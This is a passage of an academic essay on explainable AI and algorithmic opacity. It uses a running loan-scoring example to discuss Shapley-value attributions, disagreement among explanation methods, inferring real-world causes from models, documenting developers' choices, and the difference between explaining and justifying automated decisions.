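His main example of deep opacity is anonymous data. Suppose a lender removes the names from its loan records and publishes the rest. An expert can check whether current methods would identify any borrowers. But a future method might identify some, or someone might combine the records with another dataset and recognise a borrower by a rare nationality.

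No explanation of a past decision could remove this kind of ignorance, because it concerns what people might later learn from the data. It therefore matters more for consent than for the refused applicant's question, since people who hand over their bank records can't know everything they are agreeing to reveal.

One remedy Müller describes suggests that deep opacity isn't inevitable. People toss a coin before answering a sensitive question, such as whether they have ever missed a payment. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they answer yes or no at random. If a fraction *p* of them have missed a payment, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, so a result of 30% implies that *p* is about 10%. No single answer proves anything about the person who gave it, and no future method can change that. So deep opacity is a feature of raw personal data, and organisations can avoid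 some of it by never collecting data in that form.

### Is there one problem to solve?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes that there is a black box problem. She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical method makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. In her view, interpretability is only one possible solution to these problems, and people who treat it as the problem itself overlook the others.

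A lender worried about bias, for instance, can compare refusal rates for men and women with similar finances. One worried about errors can test the model on new cases, and one worried about losing control can let staff reverse refusals. None of this requires anyone to understand the model. The cosmologists likewise found the errors in their software by comparing the results of two packages, though they presumably had to read the code to correct them.

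Krishnan also doubts that a causal account of a neural network would justify its output. She compares it to a person explaining an answer by describing how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper). Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, find a similar gap in the assumption, which researchers often make, that people will trust a model if someone explains it to them. People may trust a model for its past performance or its maker's reputation, and they may find an explanation unconvincing. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting AI in science may be too demanding.

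Krishnan's complaint about meaning is weaker when people name the particular condition that worries them. "This rule is nonintuitive" and "nobody kept a record of the run" are both fairly definite claims. Anyone who answers Krishnan this way concedes that there is no single black box problem but insists that there are several real ones.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) answer her argument about ends by suggesting that interpretability may be valuable in itself or, like money, useful for many purposes. The comparison with money is more promising, because people keep money partly for needs they can't foresee. Similarly, a person who understands a model may find faults that nobody suspected, such as the pneumonia model's problem with asthma, whereas direct tests work best for faults that somebody already suspects.

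Still, knowledge of a model has fewer uses than money. If Creel is right that a model can be transparent in one way but not another, fully understanding the loan formula won't help anyone find a flipped bit. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* makes a narrower claim, that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it threatens efforts to make sure a model works beyond the cases its developers used or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. Grote follows Krishnan's advice to start from the ends, and leaves open that understanding the model may sometimes be the best way to reach them.

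### What it would take to understand a system

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* proposes defining transparency, interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding. Philosophers often describe understanding as grasping how the parts of something relate to one another. Understanding a model in this sense would mean grasping how its components work together to turn inputs into outputs.

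Nobody can observe another person's grasp of a mechanism, and people are poor judges of their own. When the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to draw explanatory diagrams of everyday objects, they found that people had overestimated how well they understood those objects. This is a further problem for Besold and Uckelman's requirement that the recipient of an explanation feel that the search is over.

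Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe understanding by what a person can do. They group the relevant abilities into six clusters, roughly from the least to the most demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level. For the loan, they might look like this:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
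| Recognising | knowing that "−1" is a credit score |
| Assessing | judging whether a refusal was reasonable |
| Predicting | working out that an income of £36,000 would be enough |
| Intervening | changing the application or the model to get a different result |
| Explaining | describing how the income and the cut-off led to the refusal |
| Designing | specifying a scoring system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

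Training a neural network doesn't count as designing one, because the engineers don't specify how it will work.

Researchers can test these abilities directly. In one study that Speith and colleagues cite, participants had to work out the output of a decision tree (a branching set of yes-or-no rules) and identify which inputs would have to change to produce a different output. The tasks measured prediction and intervention without asking participants whether they felt they understood.

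A defender of grasping could object that someone may have an ability without understanding anything. Speith and colleagues imagine a careers consultant who can predict from experience that an employer's hiring system will rank a client highly, but who may have no idea why. If the employer retrains the system, the consultant's predictions could start to fail without warning, whereas someone who knew the mechanism might be able to tell which predictions still held. This difference is a good reason to care about mechanisms, but it is also a difference in ability, which researchers could detect by testing people on unfamiliar cases.

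A person can have one of these abilities without the other, just as a system can be opaque in one way but not another. An applicant who can predict the lender's decision for every day of the week may still be unable to assess the Tuesday rule. Someone else may see that an image classifier has mislabelled a photograph but have been unable to predict the mistake. Which ability matters depends on the task. A job applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether a protected characteristic, such as sex, influenced one rejection. An auditor certifying the hiring system as fair needs to assess its results across many applicants and predict that it will keep treating groups fairly after the audit ends.

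## Should the explanation describe the output, the model or the world?

The rejected job applicant and the auditor need different abilities because they ask about different things. The applicant wants an account of one output, which researchers call a local explanation. The auditor wants an account of how the model behaves over all cases, which is called a global explanation. Other people may ask about the model's internal mechanism, the data that shaped it, or the real-world relationship behind its predictions.

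Each target leads to a different explanation of the refused loan. The output is explained by the applicant's income, which is £10,000 below average and so gives a score of −1. The model's behaviour is that every extra £1,000 of income raises any applicant's score by 0.1. Its mechanism is a subtraction followed by a division. The score also depends on the data. Suppose the lender took its average of £40,000 from records of past applicants. If those records had come from a richer city with an average of £50,000, the same person would have scored −2. The real-world relationship is whether people who earn less also repay less often, which the formula doesn't show.

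In a model this simple, behaviour and mechanism are almost the same thing, but engineers can record a neural network's outputs for a million cases without learning how the network produces them.

A true account of one output can also mislead someone about the rest of the model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare local approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. In the credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, a local explanation for an applicant who has spent five months at an address would correctly report that staying a few months longer lowers the score by nine points. But applicants regain those points after seven and a half years, so "long residence lowers your score" is false as a general rule. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that people who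 receive a local approximation need to know where it stops working, and that developers rarely test this or tell them.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts explanations by the questions they answer. He takes this scheme from David Marr's 1982 account of how to explain minds and brains, which is still influential in cognitive science. *What* questions ask which output a system gives for which input. *Why* questions ask what in the system's surroundings makes this behaviour appropriate. *How* questions ask for the steps between input and output, and *where* questions ask which physical parts carry out those steps.

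Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of a loan from facts such as income, date of birth and address. A bank teller who types in the facts needs to know what the system does with them and how to format dates. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 stands for a high financial risk. An examiner needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Zednik treats the employee's and the examiner's questions as *why* questions, because both are about how numbers inside the system relate to people and circumstances outside it. Developers mostly ask *how* questions, since they may have to change the system. *Where* questions matter to people who maintain special hardware, and sometimes to customers who want to know which country their data is stored in.

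An experiment by Hupkes and colleagues, which Zednik describes, illustrates a *how* question. They studied a neural network that worked out sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. If it solved the inner bracket first, it should hold the number −1 after reading the 3. If it instead kept a running total, flipping the signs as needed, it should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such intermediate values from the first one's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. Both procedures give the same answer, so the researchers could not have worked out which one the network used from its outputs alone.

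To answer *why* questions, people look beyond the model to the world, which Zednik calls "looking out". He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A description of its outputs for those photographs would have suggested that it could tell the tanks apart. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, would probably have highlighted the clouds.

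Zednik also assigns the loan applicant to the *why* group, because applicants own their personal data while the company owns the processes that handle it. This argument about ownership doesn't show which explanation an applicant needs. Someone who wants to check the arithmetic behind a score of −1 has to know what the formula does. The *why* category also mixes facts about the model with facts about the world. "Your low income counted against you" describes what the model associates with risk, but not whether low income really goes with missed payments. Zednik's definition of a *why* answer requires both, since the system's behaviour has to match a regularity in its surroundings.

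In 2017 Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who work on law and technology policy, distinguished model-centred explanations from subject-centred ones. A model-centred explanation covers the whole system, including its developers' intentions, the kind of model they chose, the data they used and how they tested it. A subject-centred explanation starts from one person's record. It might tell that person which changes would have led to a different result, which past applicants were most similar, or how often the model is wrong about people like them.

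This contrast doesn't quite match the one between local and global explanations. An error rate for similar applicants is centred on the subject, but to calculate it the lender needs many cases and must know who actually repaid. So an explanation can start from one person's record and still depend on facts about other people and the world.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose the applicant asks only how much each input contributed to the output, a score of −1. The standard method for answering this requires a choice between describing the model and describing the data, even though the question seems to be about the model alone.

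The method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earn by cooperating. Here the players are the model's inputs. The idea is to reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output changes at each step, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

The symbols mean the following:

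- φᵢ is the share of the output that goes to input *i*.
- *n* is the number of inputs, and *n*! is the number of orders in which someone could reveal them. With two inputs, *n*! = 2.
- *R* is one such order, and Σ_R means adding up the results for all of them.
- S_R is the set of inputs that come before *i* in that order, and S_R ∪ {i} is the same set with *i* added.
- *v*(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the inputs in S are known.

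*v* is difficult to define because the lender's formula needs an income. If only the neighbourhood is known, someone has to decide what to use in place of the income.

The model's two inputs, income and neighbourhood wealth, are measured in standard deviations from the average. The applicant has −1 for income and −2 for neighbourhood wealth, and the score equals income. Suppose the inputs are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.5, so people in richer neighbourhoods tend to earn more.

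One option is to replace an absent input independently, by drawing values from the whole population and ignoring what is known about the applicant. The expected income is then 0 whatever the neighbourhood. The other option is to fill in what usually accompanies the known input. For standardised normal inputs, the expected income is the correlation multiplied by the neighbourhood figure:

0.5 × (−2) = −1

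In pounds, people from such neighbourhoods earn £30,000 on average, which happens to be what this applicant earns. The two options give these values of *v*:

| Known inputs | Absent inputs replaced independently | Absent inputs filled in from known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | −1 | −1 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Only the third row differs, but it changes the result. With independent replacement, the steps are:

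- Income first: income gets −1 − 0 = −1, then the neighbourhood gets −1 − (−1) = 0.
- Neighbourhood first: the neighbourhood gets 0 − 0 = 0, then income gets −1 − 0 = −1.
- Averages: income (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, and neighbourhood (0 + 0)/2 = 0.

If the absent input is filled in from the known one, they are:

- Income first: income gets −1 − 0 = −1, then the neighbourhood gets −1 − (−1) = 0.
- Neighbourhood first: the neighbourhood gets −1 − 0 = −1, then income gets −1 − (−1) = 0.
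- Averages: income (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5, and neighbourhood (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.

Both pairs add up to −1, as they should. But the second pair assigns half the score to an input the model never uses.

An applicant could easily misunderstand that second pair. The lender's cut-off is −0.5, so someone told that their neighbourhood lowered their score by 0.5 might wrongly conclude that they would have got the loan if they lived somewhere average. The method also gives odd-looking results for approved applicants. Someone from the same neighbourhood with an average income scores 0, which the method divides into −0.5 for the neighbourhood and +0.5 for income. The +0.5 makes sense only as a comparison with the income expected of someone living there.

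### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values for machine learning, defined *v* in the second way. This was hard to compute, so their software approximated it with independent replacement, and other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that trying to improve it was a mistake, because independent replacement was already the right method.

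Their argument separates a fact about a person from the number entered into the computer. In the world, income and neighbourhood may influence each other or share a cause. Inside the computer, a number can affect the output only directly, and a technician could change one number without changing the other. An input's contribution is therefore how the output would change if someone set that number by hand. The other inputs would not change in response, so they should keep their usual distribution. On this view, a method that gives the neighbourhood −0.5 is wrong, because changing the neighbourhood figure could never affect the score.

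Janzing and colleagues support this with tests on linear models, where they define an input's correct share as its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Independent replacement came much closer to those shares. But the tests can't persuade someone who wants attributions to reflect correlations, because that definition already leaves correlations out.

Independent replacement ignores correlations, so it can also combine facts that never occur together, such as an age of 19 with 20 years in the same job. The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, since nothing in its training data resembled them, and the attribution then depends partly on that output. This doesn't matter for the loan formula, which is linear, but it could matter a great deal for a neural network.

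Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right choice depends on the purpose. They compared the two versions in two settings. In the first, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each borrower's features by their Shapley values, then changed up to ten of them to the average, one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement. The other version gave credit to features the model hardly used, and changing those made little difference.

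In the second, they took real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia and invented a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones. This time, filling in from known inputs found more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to test doesn't care which of several correlated genes the model picked, so it helps to spread the credit among them.

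Chen and colleagues call the first kind of attribution true to the model and the second true to the data. Their lending test measures changes in the model's output, so it was always likely to favour the first kind. The test is still fair for this purpose, because this model refused the applicant. The right division for the applicant is −1 and 0.

They also suggest using the other version to detect bias. They trained a model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received credit when they filled in absent inputs from known ones, because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs the model did use. Similarly, the −0.5 for the neighbourhood could alert an inspector that the lender's formula disadvantages people from poor areas even though it does not use the address.

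The inspector can find this out more directly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own example. In neighbourhoods two standard deviations below average, incomes are centred on −1 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. About 72% of people there fall below the cut-off of −0.5, compared with about 28% in an average neighbourhood. These percentages describe the model's behaviour over many cases, which is what the inspector wanted to know, and they are much harder to misread than a share of one person's score.

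Neither version uses information about cause and effect outside the computer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that does, because a change in one input may cause a change in another. For the loan, this would mean asking why income and neighbourhood are correlated. If living in a poor area makes it harder to find well-paid work, the neighbourhood would receive −0.5 as an indirect cause of the low score. If people with low incomes move to cheaper areas instead, it would receive 0. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so this attribution requires knowledge of the world from another source.

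### When explanations disagree

Analysts who work with complex models face many more choices than this. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their jobs. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They minded if the methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction they pushed the prediction, but not if only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a refusal under one method and against it under another.

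Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying six methods, including LIME and a version of Shapley values, to eight models trained on four datasets of criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and the Shapley method had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image, but two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

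Some of the higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement between the methods than they seem. The criminal records had only seven features, and one measure was the overlap between each method's five top-ranked features. Any two lists of five from seven must share at least three, so this measure could never fall below 60%.

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

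Later research has concentrated on the source of the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent and what the case is compared with. Even in the loan example, the applicant's income contributes −1 when compared with the average income of £40,000, but −0.5 when compared with the £35,000 that would have been just enough. Attributions from a single method can also disagree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines models that detect floods in radar images, describes how an attribution shifts when an analyst changes how the method covers up parts of the image.

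Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, and that researchers should report the assumptions behind each. This is right about the two divisions of the loan score, since each is a correct answer to its own question. But other disagreements can involve unfaithful explanations, even if the analyst reports every assumption. Krishna and colleagues found signs that methods disagree more about complex models, and suggest that this may be because each method gets such models wrong in its own way.

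*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce disagreement by dividing cases into groups within which the methods agree. It attributes the disagreement to correlation between inputs, as in the loan example, and to interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a model's output includes the term 3 × A × B, where B is equally often 1 and −1. A method that considers A alone will find no effect on average, while a method that considers A together with all the other inputs will find a large one. If analysts look separately at the cases where B is 1 and where B is −1, both methods give the same answer.

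Making the two methods agree in this way can change the question they answer. Suppose an analyst applies the idea to the loan by looking only at people from neighbourhoods two standard deviations below average. The neighbourhood value is then the same for everyone, so the two ways of filling in absent inputs agree. But the average score in this group is −1, the same as the applicant's, so both methods report that income and neighbourhood each contributed 0. They now compare the applicant with people from similar neighbourhoods and no longer explain why the applicant scored lower than most people.

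Explanations can also disagree between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) applied the same explanation method to pairs of such models. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two explanations ranked the inputs so differently that their rank correlation was below 0.5. Explanations usually agreed for models of the same type, and the conflicts were mostly between types, such as a set of decision trees and a linear model. In one example, both kinds of model rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the trees (38% of the total) and age for the linear model (42%).

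Both explanations may accurately describe their own models, because two models can sort people into the same groups by different calculations. But they can't both be correct as findings about crime, since prior convictions and age can't both be the main reason people reoffend.

### From the model to the world

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Rudin does, that explanations in this field by default describe the model and not the world. It also distinguishes causes from correlations. *What does explainable AI explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023) combines the two distinctions, so an explanation can concern a correlation or a cause, in the model or in the thing modelled. For example, "a low income causes a low score" is a true causal claim about the lender's formula, because changing the income changes the score. But the formula is no evidence for the causal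 claim about borrowers, that a low income makes them default.

An input can even matter to a model without being connected to the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses age to predict loan defaults, although age itself doesn't predict them. Suppose typical savings are £20,000 at age 30 and £40,000 at 50, and people repay reliably if they have saved a lot for their age. A good model would subtract the typical figure for each person's age from their savings. A 30-year-old and a 50-year-old with £25,000 each would then get very different results, because the first is £5,000 above the typical figure and the second is £15,000 below it. Feature attribution would correctly show that age had a large effect on both outputs. Yet 50-year-olds as a group might default just as often as 30-year-olds. A loan officer who took the attribution as a fact about borrowers would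 distrust older applicants for no good reason.

The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, and Afroogh and colleagues seem to confuse them. They describe a model that used the text of requests for brain scans to choose how to perform each scan. An attribution method highlighted certain words, and deleting those words made the model perform much worse. Medical experts found that many of the highlighted words were generic and that the method often missed the important clinical terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlighting misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the deletions suggest that the model did rely on those words. The experts' findings are better evidence that the model's reasons were poor, in which case the explanation was useful because it showed them.

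Afroogh and colleagues also want explanations to meet scientific standards and to be grounded in real-world causes. That is too strict for some purposes. The lender's model is itself part of the world, so its formula and cut-off explain the refusal even if the formula is wrong about who repays. The standard is appropriate when the lender also says that the applicant is a bad risk.

Sullivan argues that opacity is largely a problem of connecting a model to its subject. She compares two equally opaque networks, one that recognises skin cancer from photographs and one that was supposed to infer sexual orientation from faces. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to disease, so the first network can add to what they know. There was no comparable evidence that faces reveal sexual orientation, so the second network's success could have been due to almost anything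 in the photographs, such as grooming or the choice of picture.

Her argument explains why examining how a model works often fails to settle questions about the world. A complete description of the face classifier would identify the pixels it used but not explain why they correlate with the label. The argument is less convincing if it means that the inside of the model hardly matters. The evidence about moles supports the skin-cancer network only if the network's output depends on the moles. If it depended instead on rulers that dermatologists had placed beside suspicious moles, the existing research on moles would be irrelevant, and someone would have to examine the model to discover this.

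Drawing conclusions about the world from a model therefore requires evidence about both, and how much depends on the claim. The more modest claim is that two things tend to occur together, for instance that applicants with low incomes miss more payments. To support it, the model has to predict well for new people of the kind the claim is about, and the attribution has to account for the correlations among the model's inputs. Freiesleben adds that researchers should calculate how uncertain the inference is, and his thesis gives a way to do this for two common methods. It would also help if accurate models of different types produced similar explanations, since Thackshanaramana B's results show how much an explanation can depend on the type of model.

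A lender can't meet these conditions from its own files if they contain no repayment records for people below the cut-off. It could collect such records by approving a small random sample of those applicants and waiting to see who repays.

Afroogh and colleagues say that a causal claim has to be about what would change if someone actively altered one of the variables, and that it needs support from evidence of causal structure and from results that hold up in different settings. Such evidence normally comes from experiments or situations that resemble them, and it still rests on assumptions, for example that no hidden factor is responsible. In their gene test, Chen and colleagues knew which genes affected the drug response because they had made up the response themselves. Real research lacks that advantage, so in a laboratory a high Shapley value would only be a reason to alter the activity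 of that gene and measure what happened.

For the loan, the comparable evidence might come from people whose pay rose for reasons unrelated to their habits, such as an increase in the minimum wage. If they then missed fewer payments than similar people whose pay stayed the same, and this also happened in other cities and in bad years, the lender could reasonably say that low income causes defaults. That would still be a claim about borrowers on average. The person who earns £30,000 might never have missed a payment and might be no more reliable on £35,000.

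## Must the choices of the people behind the model be explained too?

If the lender ran those studies and established that low income causes missed payments, it could defend its formula as well as describe it. But the applicant could still ask why the lender predicts repayment and not something else, why it looks at income and ignores savings, and why it drew the line at £35,000. People made those choices, and their reasons can't be found in a description of the formula.

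### Where the line came from

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £1,000 and a default costs it £9,000. If a fraction *p* of borrowers repay, the average result per loan is

*p* × £1,000 − (1 − *p*) × £9,000

Suppose also that a trial has shown the lender how often people on different incomes repay:

| Income | Share who repay | Average result per loan |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 95% | £500 gain |
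| £35,000 | 90% | £0 |
| £30,000 | 85% | £500 loss |

A lender that wants to maximise profit will set its minimum income at £35,000, where loans just break even. A more cautious lender, which wants at most one borrower in twenty to default at any income, will set it at £40,000. A credit union whose members want to help poorer borrowers might set it at £30,000 and absorb the losses. All three can use the same formula and data, but only the credit union would lend to the applicant who earns £30,000.

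The goal can also change what the model predicts. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender seeking profit might predict expected profit per applicant instead of the likelihood of default. A lender that wants to reach people whom others overlook might pay for new kinds of data, an expense traditional credit scorers tend to avoid. Using a score at all was also a choice, which banks made partly to save the cost of working with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. A lender could return to that practice, but it would probably have to charge everyone more interest.

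Sometimes the available records determine what a model predicts. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge wants to know whether the defendant would commit a serious crime, but the records may cover arrests for any crime, which is a different and biased measure.

Once a model is built, someone still has to decide how to use its output. Selbst and Barocas imagine one creditor that automatically rejects anyone with a predicted chance of default above 50%, and a credit union that sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. They also describe a predatory lender whose wrongdoing people could recognize without examining the model. It uses an accurate prediction of default to find people in underserved areas who will accept inflated interest rates.

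The same thing has happened outside lending. Police in Chicago used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a given year. The city had sought funding for the project by saying it would offer those people social services, but it only put them under surveillance. An explanation of how the model chose the 400 would be the same whether the city used the list for social services or for surveillance.

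### Writing the choices down

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document these choices as they make them. The record would cover the outcome the model predicts, the data the team collected and the inputs it considered. It would also describe the options the team rejected, including doing nothing, with the reasons and the likely effects of each. They take the idea from the environmental impact statements that American law has required since 1970. A public body would publish a draft and invite comments, while a company might keep its record private until a court or regulator asked for it.

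They illustrate the benefit with a lender that uses social media data. The data predict default reliably, though nobody knows why, and journalists discover that the model disadvantages Black applicants, some of whom sue. The lender must then show a legitimate business need for the model. When a lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, the engineer can only answer, "the data says so." If the court insists on an intuitive connection, the lender loses.

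With a record of the project, the engineer could give a different kind of answer. Perhaps the team tested the model with and without the social-media data and found that including it narrowed the racial gap. Or perhaps more intuitive inputs worked equally well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas think that narrowing the gap is a worthwhile aim and that cost is harder to assess, but that a court should consider both.

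This is a good answer to the problem of nonintuitive rules, such as the bonus for applying on a Tuesday. Unlike the formula, a project record can show whether anybody tested that bonus on new applicants before adding it.

The record is less reliable because the lender writes it. A team that expects a lawsuit has a motive to compare its model with weak alternatives and to leave out awkward discussions. An outsider with access to the data can repeat the test with and without social media data, but can't easily verify that managers "carefully considered" fairness.

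An honest record also has limits. Selbst and Barocas hope that standards of good practice will develop, so that courts can ask whether a team took reasonable care. They accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation, and a careful team can still adopt a bad rule. Suppose the record shows that managers chose £35,000 because loans break even at that figure. An applicant who thinks the bank should lend to poorer people at a loss now knows exactly where they disagree with the bank, but has no new reason to change their mind.

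### Complexity as an excuse

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that a model's complexity does not excuse an organization, such as a lender, from accounting for it. People build software for a purpose, and somebody has to decide that it is fit for that purpose before putting it to use. That person needs grounds for the decision, and can state them even if they can't trace how the model produced any given output. If there were no grounds, Kroll would call the result malpractice. The law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome either.

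Kroll compares software with aircraft, whose designers start from properties that must always hold. For example, they may require that a pilot's control always moves the right part of the wing, and so install several motors in case one fails. A lender could require that a higher income never lowers a score, and test even the most complex model by raising the income in thousands of applications. The scoring system that Winnie Taylor described would fail a similar test for length of residence.

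Kroll is stricter than Selbst and Barocas about odd inputs. He imagines a model that finds a correlation between the quality of people's clothes and their creditworthiness. He thinks the lender should reject this model during validation, because nice clothes don't make anyone more creditworthy and applicants could exploit the rule. Selbst and Barocas would first ask why the lender used the data. Their approach seems better when an odd input reduces discrimination, though Kroll's is safer when applicants can easily change the input without becoming more likely to repay.

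Kroll shows that somebody is answerable for every system, but that person may not know what the system will do. The researchers behind the pneumonia model had a clear purpose, good data and successful tests. As Strandburg points out, they could in principle have foreseen that the records of asthma patients would be misleading, but they noticed the problem only when they read a simpler model fitted to the same data. They also suspected that the complex model had learned other dangerous patterns that the simpler one didn't reveal. An account of their choices would not have exposed these problems.

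### How public agencies give reasons

People are also decision-makers whose workings nobody can inspect, and the law has long dealt with them. Strandburg looks at how American agencies make regulations. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule with its data and reasoning, then invite public comments. When it issues the final rule, it must answer the main criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. A court can strike the rule down if the agency overlooked an important factor or gave an inadequate explanation.

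None of this requires officials to report what went on in their heads. In Strandburg's view, the law requires reasons because human decision-makers are opaque and prone to bias. Having to write out an argument exposes its gaps, as showing one's work does in mathematics. It also gives outsiders something to criticise and makes rules harder to adopt for motives that nobody would admit in public.

Strandburg thinks most of this can carry over to machine learning. Developers can explain what they tried to predict, which inputs they allowed, where the training data came from, how they tested the model and how staff should combine its output with other information. But if the model is inscrutable, they can't provide a rule that people can read in advance to look for unusual cases it would handle badly.

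That gap also affects the staff who use the score. Strandburg argues that a court can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers without knowing why lawmakers chose that figure, because the court has nothing to weigh, but that a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account to do so sensibly. A loan officer who can overrule a score is in the same position as the judge. If an applicant mentions a new job, the officer has to know whether the score already reflects it. So a lender that gives its staff discretion also has to tell them something about the model.

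The comparison fits a benefits office better than a private lender, because citizens in a democracy are the ultimate source of a public agency's goals, while applicants don't normally set a bank's. Strandburg accepts this, but adds that private lenders must follow discrimination law and that the public has an interest in fair treatment. She acknowledges that few individuals comment on most proposed regulations and that well-funded groups have more influence. She expects advocacy groups to take on much of the work and to hire data scientists to do it.

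### Causes and justifications

An account of a choice can be true without giving anyone a reason to accept the choice. Suppose the manager set the cut-off at £35,000 because it was a round number. That explains the cut-off by identifying its cause. The fact that loans break even at £35,000 may justify the cut-off, even if the manager never calculated the break-even point.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this distinction to argue that people subject to automated decisions need justifications more than explanations. They borrow two terms from the philosophy of action. A *motivating* reason is what moved someone to act, and a *normative* reason is one that counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows that the blood service will test him for it. His motive explains the donation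 but doesn't, on balance, justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

Methods such as LIME and Shapley values are meant to provide something like a motivating reason. Babic and colleagues think these methods usually fail, because they produce a simplified reconstruction of what the model did. More importantly, they argue that even a perfect explanation would not be enough. They describe a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone can understand that rule, but understanding it will make them trust the system less.

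Their model for a better approach is an appeal court. An appeal judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't investigate what the trial judge was really thinking. For an automated decision, the equivalent of sound reasons is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. That case might rest on the outcomes, the fairness of the process, or both, and they want people, not software, to make it. Suppose a system ranks 100 patients waiting for kidneys. It puts 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. One of the Black patients, Tom, is 57th. He needs to know whether anything could justify that order, and it is hard to see what would.

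Similarly, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and people's ability to challenge decisions than seeing how the algorithm works.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the idea to credit. A technical explanation might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. Górski argues that such figures are useful to engineers improving models but not to consumers. Even lawyers were unsure how to interpret such outputs when researchers showed them some. He concludes that giving consumers only technical explanations formally satisfies the law without helping them.

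Górski compares a bank that buys scores from an outside agency with a court that consults an expert. Courts rarely depart from the expert's opinion, but a court can't just say in its judgment that an expert has decided. The bank should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual terms that apply, and show how these justify the refusal. For the applicant who earns £30,000, the bank might state the recorded income, its policy on repayment risk, and why that policy rules out this loan.

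### Justified on what basis?

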